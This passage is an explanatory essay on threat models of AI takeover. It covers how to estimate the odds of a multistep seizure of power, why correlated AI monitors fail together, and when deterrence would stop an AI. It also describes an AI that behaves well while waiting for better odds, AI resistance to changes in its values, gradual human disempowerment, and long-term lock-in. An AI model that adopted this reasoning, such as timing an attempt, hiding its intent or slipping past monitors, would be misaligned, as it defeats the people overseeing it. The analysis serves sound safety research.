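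Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can also make a plan look less likely to work than it is. Suppose we don't know how capable an AI is, and its chance at every step is equally likely to be 99 or 81 per cent. The average is 90 per cent, which multiplied over ten steps gives a 35 per cent chance that they all succeed, but the actual chance is 51 per cent. An AI that completes the first nine steps is probably the more capable kind, so its chance at the tenth is about 96 per cent. The same uncertainty makes extra routes less useful, because an AI that is bad at one is probably bad at the others. With three ten-step routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if the chance at every step were known to be 90 per cent.

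People who rely on several defences face the same problem. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to watch more powerful systems for signs of malice. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, independently of one another, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But three copies of the same monitor might all miss the same 10 per cent. Kraus also thinks a superintelligence might struggle against billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

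### Would uncertainty deter an AI?

A cautious AI might not try a plan with only a 35 per cent chance of success. Barak and Edelman note that society restrains dangerous people by making harmful acts difficult, by penalizing those who commit them, and by teaching people not to want to commit them. They think AI safety research has concentrated on the AI equivalent of teaching because researchers expected the other two methods to be impossible against a very powerful system. Barak and Edelman doubt that those methods would be impossible.

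Deterrence depends on what the AI has to lose. Let p be the chance that its attempt succeeds, and let s be how much of its goal it expects to achieve by behaving well, where 1 is everything it wants. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, an AI that maximises its expected success will make the attempt when

p > s

An AI with a 35 per cent chance of seizing power will behave if it expects to achieve half its goal by behaving, but not if it expects only a tenth. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next week with a system that has different goals may have almost nothing to lose, so even a 1 per cent chance could be worth taking.

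A target that allows partial success makes deterrence easier. An AI that would be content with a billion dollars might earn a good part of it honestly, and a failed attempt to seize power would put those earnings at risk. An AI that cares only about ruling the world gains nothing from behaving well, and one with very large ambitions gains almost nothing, because anything it could earn honestly would be a negligible share of what it wants.

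Uncertainty may also only delay an attempt. Suppose an AI has a 35 per cent chance of success now and expects to have a 72 per cent chance in a year, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its developers will replace it before then. If it waits, its overall chance of success is 58 per cent (0.8 × 0.72). An AI that waited would behave well for the year, and people might not be able to tell it from one that had no such plan. The delay helps them only if they use it to improve their defences.

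Finally, an AI must estimate p using a world model that may be wrong, and planners tend to overestimate how well their chosen plan will work. If 100 AI systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of overestimating p badly enough to act, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will act. Its attempt would probably fail, but could still do great harm.

### Losing influence without a planner

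Humans could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can ignore them more easily.

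Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work. A firm that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human decisions may fear falling behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting the government to tax AI companies and share out the money would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

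Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that nobody is steering, so the objection that nobody can steer a society towards a distant outcome doesn't apply to it. But their long-range forecast still requires a form of closure, meaning that competition and the falling need for human work have to lead to much the same result however people respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people's response could change the outcome. He objects that this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This anticipation might cause the biggest disruptions, before AI is advanced enough to cause them itself.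 Those disruptions could slow the trend, reverse it or send society in another direction.

Jedlička's complaint is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do explain why attempts to resist might backfire. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, and their forecast depends on that comparison.

A second objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical review written as rough notes, argues that people would understand the risk much better once it began to appear, and could use powerful AI to help deal with it. This is reasonable, provided that people notice the problem while they still have enough influence to act.

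For example, suppose humans start with 100 points of influence. Each year they lose 3 points but can win back up to 5 per cent of what they still have. At 100 points, they can win back 5 points a year, more than they lose. At 60, they can just hold steady. At 50, they can win back only 2.5 points, so they keep losing influence however hard they try, and have none left after about 37 years. If they did nothing at first, they would have about 13 years to act before they fell below 60 points and could no longer stop the decline. Kulveit and colleagues say that finding the real thresholds is still an open research question.

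The same review also argues that some humans would probably keep their influence. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and AI systems could invest the proceeds for them. The people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The review therefore concludes that power would probably become concentrated in a small group of people, unless AI systems fail to do what their owners want. Its rough guess is that if the technical problem of aligning AI is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

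Defenders of the scenario reply that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, although he has no real say in how the government spends it. But English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and the execution of Charles I, so the example is weak evidence that rulers lose power without noticing. The disagreement may not matter much to most people, because someone with no job, no savings and a vote that changes nothing has lost influence whether machines or a few dozen executives now hold it.

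### Keeping an order in place

A planner that overpowered humanity would also have to stay in power. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the risk of losing power below about 7 in 10 million each year.

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that this kind of stability may be feasible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the same intellectual work as people. An institution run by such systems, they argued, could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Researchers call this *lock-in*. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have given it the means to defend itself, so their argument doesn't show that an AI could get into such a position by force.

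Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors have different ideas, but software can be copied exactly. Suppose an institution stores several copies of its goals, compares them every year and replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about three times in a million years, and a majority of five about once in 100 million years. If this were the only risk, five copies would give the goals at least an even chance of lasting a million years, but three would not.

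The institution also wouldn't need a forecast for the next million years. Like a thermostat, it could monitor a few large-scale features of the world, such as whether anyone was building a rival army, and act while any change was still small. Music and fashion could still change unpredictably. This is the strongest case for a coarse model, because the institution's power makes up for its limited foresight.

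The copies protect only against random errors. Any gap in the goals appears in every copy. For example, an instruction to protect humans might not specify whether a digital copy of a person counts as human, and the institution would have to interpret the instruction as the world changed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the related worry that a dominant AI might change as it improved itself or built a more powerful successor. It also notes that an AI would resist any change to its values, because the change would conflict with its current values. But an AI can resist only the changes it recognises, and each of a series of small reinterpretations might look acceptable.

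Other objections concern how long such an order would last. According to *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in forever. Even if that is right, the order would be permanent in practice for anyone living under it. A world without rivals might also become stagnant and badly run well before then, as large organisations sometimes do.

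Some people who take lock-in seriously are cautious about it. *Weak point in “most important century”* says that its author's earlier discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to the common objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over a long enough time. Forethought's summary of that paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AI-run institutions among several developments that could make such effects last, but its author is "not very confident" that these developments will occur.
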